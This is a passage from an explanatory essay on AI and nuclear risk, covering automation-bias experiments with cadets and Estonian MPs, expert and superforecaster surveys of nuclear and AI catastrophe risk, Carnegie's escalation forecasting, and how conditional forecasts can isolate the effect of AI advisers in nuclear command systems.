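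The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can recognise the aircraft need less help. The difference between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They suspect that military training explains it but say they cannot prove this. The groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when more people had used AI.

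The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. In the experiment, the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so the cadets were trusting a label. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, which it would be in real life. But if an army's suppliers exaggerated their testing, the same habit could mislead its soldiers.

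People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. They report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably far too high, because they seem to have counted rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI and so had no reason to switch. The number of rounds they analysed is about what one would expect if those rounds were included.

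### From cadets and MPs to officers and leaders

The aircraft task resembles the job of a junior operator, such as a member of the Patriot crew that had a minute to identify the British Tornado in 2003. It is much less like the job of a president who hears that missiles may be coming. The cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with older officers, who may be easier or harder to mislead.

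The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong answer. It could not test whether people fail to act because a machine gives no alert, as they might if warning software missed an attack. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People might therefore trust a warning system that had worked for twenty years more than participants trusted the AI in this experiment.

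The Estonia experiments come closer to real decision-makers because MPs can influence a prime minister. But MPs answering a questionnaire have no intelligence briefing and cannot consult allies. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public usually responded in the same direction. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because studies have found large gaps between elite and public support for using them. The experiments give some reason to think that automation could make a leader more hesitant, but they cannot show whether a particular leader would back down.

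### What forecasters expect

Forecasters try to estimate the probability of nuclear war, which no experiment can measure. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of this kind, asked participants for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the study between March and August 2024. Participants included "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments.

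| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Participants also said how their forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. The median expert's estimate of the risk would triple after a conflict between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people, and more than double after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect. That is surprising, because deterrence theorists treat hidden submarines as the main guarantee of retaliation. Perhaps most participants thought that enough submarines would stay hidden after a modest improvement in detection, or that a catastrophe was more likely to start with a conventional war than with a planned disarming strike.

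Experts who gave high estimates mentioned new military technologies as one reason, along with current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. One of the six general policies in the survey dealt directly with AI. It would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on how to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (NC3) and suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk of catastrophe. The other five included a crisis communications network and a ban on nuclear tests, so how much of the risk experts attributed to AI cannot be inferred from the combined figure.

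The Forecasting Research Institute addressed AI more directly in a 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 5 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Both the optimists and the pessimists argued that faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt.

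These forecasts cover every way in which AI could cause such a catastrophe, and a nuclear war that killed 10 million people would fall far below the threshold. They are therefore not estimates of how AI affects strategic stability. Participants also forecast the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, so superforecasters are not always less worried than experts.

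### Disagreement step by step

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) looked for the source of such disagreements. It drew on three workshops in 2024, in which 36 experts considered possible American conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop began with four short scenarios set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would pass from one threshold to the next, such as from 100 more deaths to a nuclear alert, and from the alert to nuclear use in the region. They could also let a crisis skip a threshold.

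The estimates differed enormously. Carnegie attributes this mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works, which the forecasts revealed. For example, participants disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after the fighting became a conventional war. The order matters for AI because software that speeds up targeting might cause deaths before an alert, while software that threatens hidden missiles might prompt the alert first.

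Moderate disagreements about each step in a sequence can produce a very large disagreement about the whole sequence. Suppose one forecaster gives each of five steps a 20 per cent chance and another gives each 40 per cent. The first puts the whole sequence at 0.03 per cent and the second at 1 per cent, about 32 times as high. Real forecasters have differed by far more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Carnegie reports that the highest estimate was 0.02 per cent, about four million times the lowest.

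Carnegie still found the method useful for choosing policies. Its results suggested that governments should pay more attention to preventing nuclear alerts and to limiting escalation after a first nuclear strike.

### How far to trust the numbers

Nuclear forecasters may wait decades and still learn almost nothing about how accurate they were, unlike weather forecasters, who improve because they soon find out whether it rained. For example, someone in 2024 might have considered the experts' estimate of 5 per cent and the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe has happened by 2045, the probability that the experts were right will have fallen only from 50 to 49 per cent.

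Past surveys have the same problem. Williams and colleagues mention a 2005 survey in which 79 specialists gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but a 20 per cent forecast gives that outcome an 80 per cent chance. Most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions that resolved within six months, and skill on those questions may not extend to forecasting a war two decades away.

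The participants were also not a random sample. Williams and colleagues e-mailed 514 specialists directly. Very few of the 110 who completed the first survey came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. People who worry about nuclear war may have been more willing to spend hours on a survey about it, which could explain part of the fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters. But superforecasters may equally have missed dangers that specialists know well.

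Forecasts about AI can be checked sooner, and they have been poor. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's result does not show that 1 per cent is too low, because a forecaster who is wrong about the pace of AI may still be right about nuclear war.

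An error in forecasting the pace of AI matters more when the risk depends on that pace. If the risk is 1 per cent with slow progress and 5 per cent with rapid progress, ignoring anything in between, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance should put the overall risk at 1.8 per cent. If the right chance was 60 per cent, the overall risk should be 3.4 per cent, even though the forecaster judged the danger of each future correctly.

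Governments use such numbers despite their weaknesses. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Carnegie cites, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. Washington then began a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them. Russia withdrew its troops before Ukraine could encircle them, so nobody can say whether the estimate was accurate.

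### Isolating the effect of AI

The Kherson estimate was a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. To measure the effect of AI, a researcher could ask for two such forecasts: the chance that a state will use a nuclear weapon in war by 2035 if some nuclear power's leaders have an AI adviser in their command system by 2030, and the chance if none do. The difference between the two may not be the effect of the adviser.

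Imagine a forecaster who thinks that AI advisers make no difference to the risk, but that governments are more likely to adopt them when international tension is high. The forecaster divides the possible futures like this:

| Future | Probability | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| High tension, AI adviser | 15% | 5% |
| High tension, no AI adviser | 10% | 5% |
| Low tension, AI adviser | 15% | 1% |
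| Low tension, no AI adviser | 60% | 1% |

The average risk is 3 per cent in futures with an adviser, because half of them are tense, and about 1.6 per cent in futures without one, because only a seventh of them are. Comparing the two conditional forecasts suggests that AI nearly doubles the risk, even though this forecaster believes it has no effect.

Asking for all four figures in the last column solves the problem, because the researcher can then compare futures with the same level of tension. A forecaster who thought that AI advice was dangerous in a crisis might raise the first figure from 5 to 7 per cent and leave the others unchanged. An adviser would then add 2 percentage points to the risk when tension is high and nothing when it is low. Since high tension has a 25 per cent chance, having an adviser in every future instead of none would raise the overall risk from 2 to 2.5 per cent.

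Williams and colleagues used a simpler method for policies, telling participants to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. An arms control treaty, for example, might reduce the number of weapons, but it would also be a sign that relations had already improved. The researchers gave no such instruction for events such as an invasion of Taiwan, so those figures combine the effects of an event with what it would reveal about the world.

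Such questions are hard to answer. A third of the participants in that study gave at least one set of conditional forecasts that contradicted itself or their written reasoning, and the researchers discarded those answers. Questions about AI have a further difficulty, because a government may hide what it has installed, and nobody could then say in 2030 whether the condition had been met. Forecasters could avoid this problem by asking about something public, such as whether a defence ministry has announced a contract for an AI adviser in its nuclear command system.
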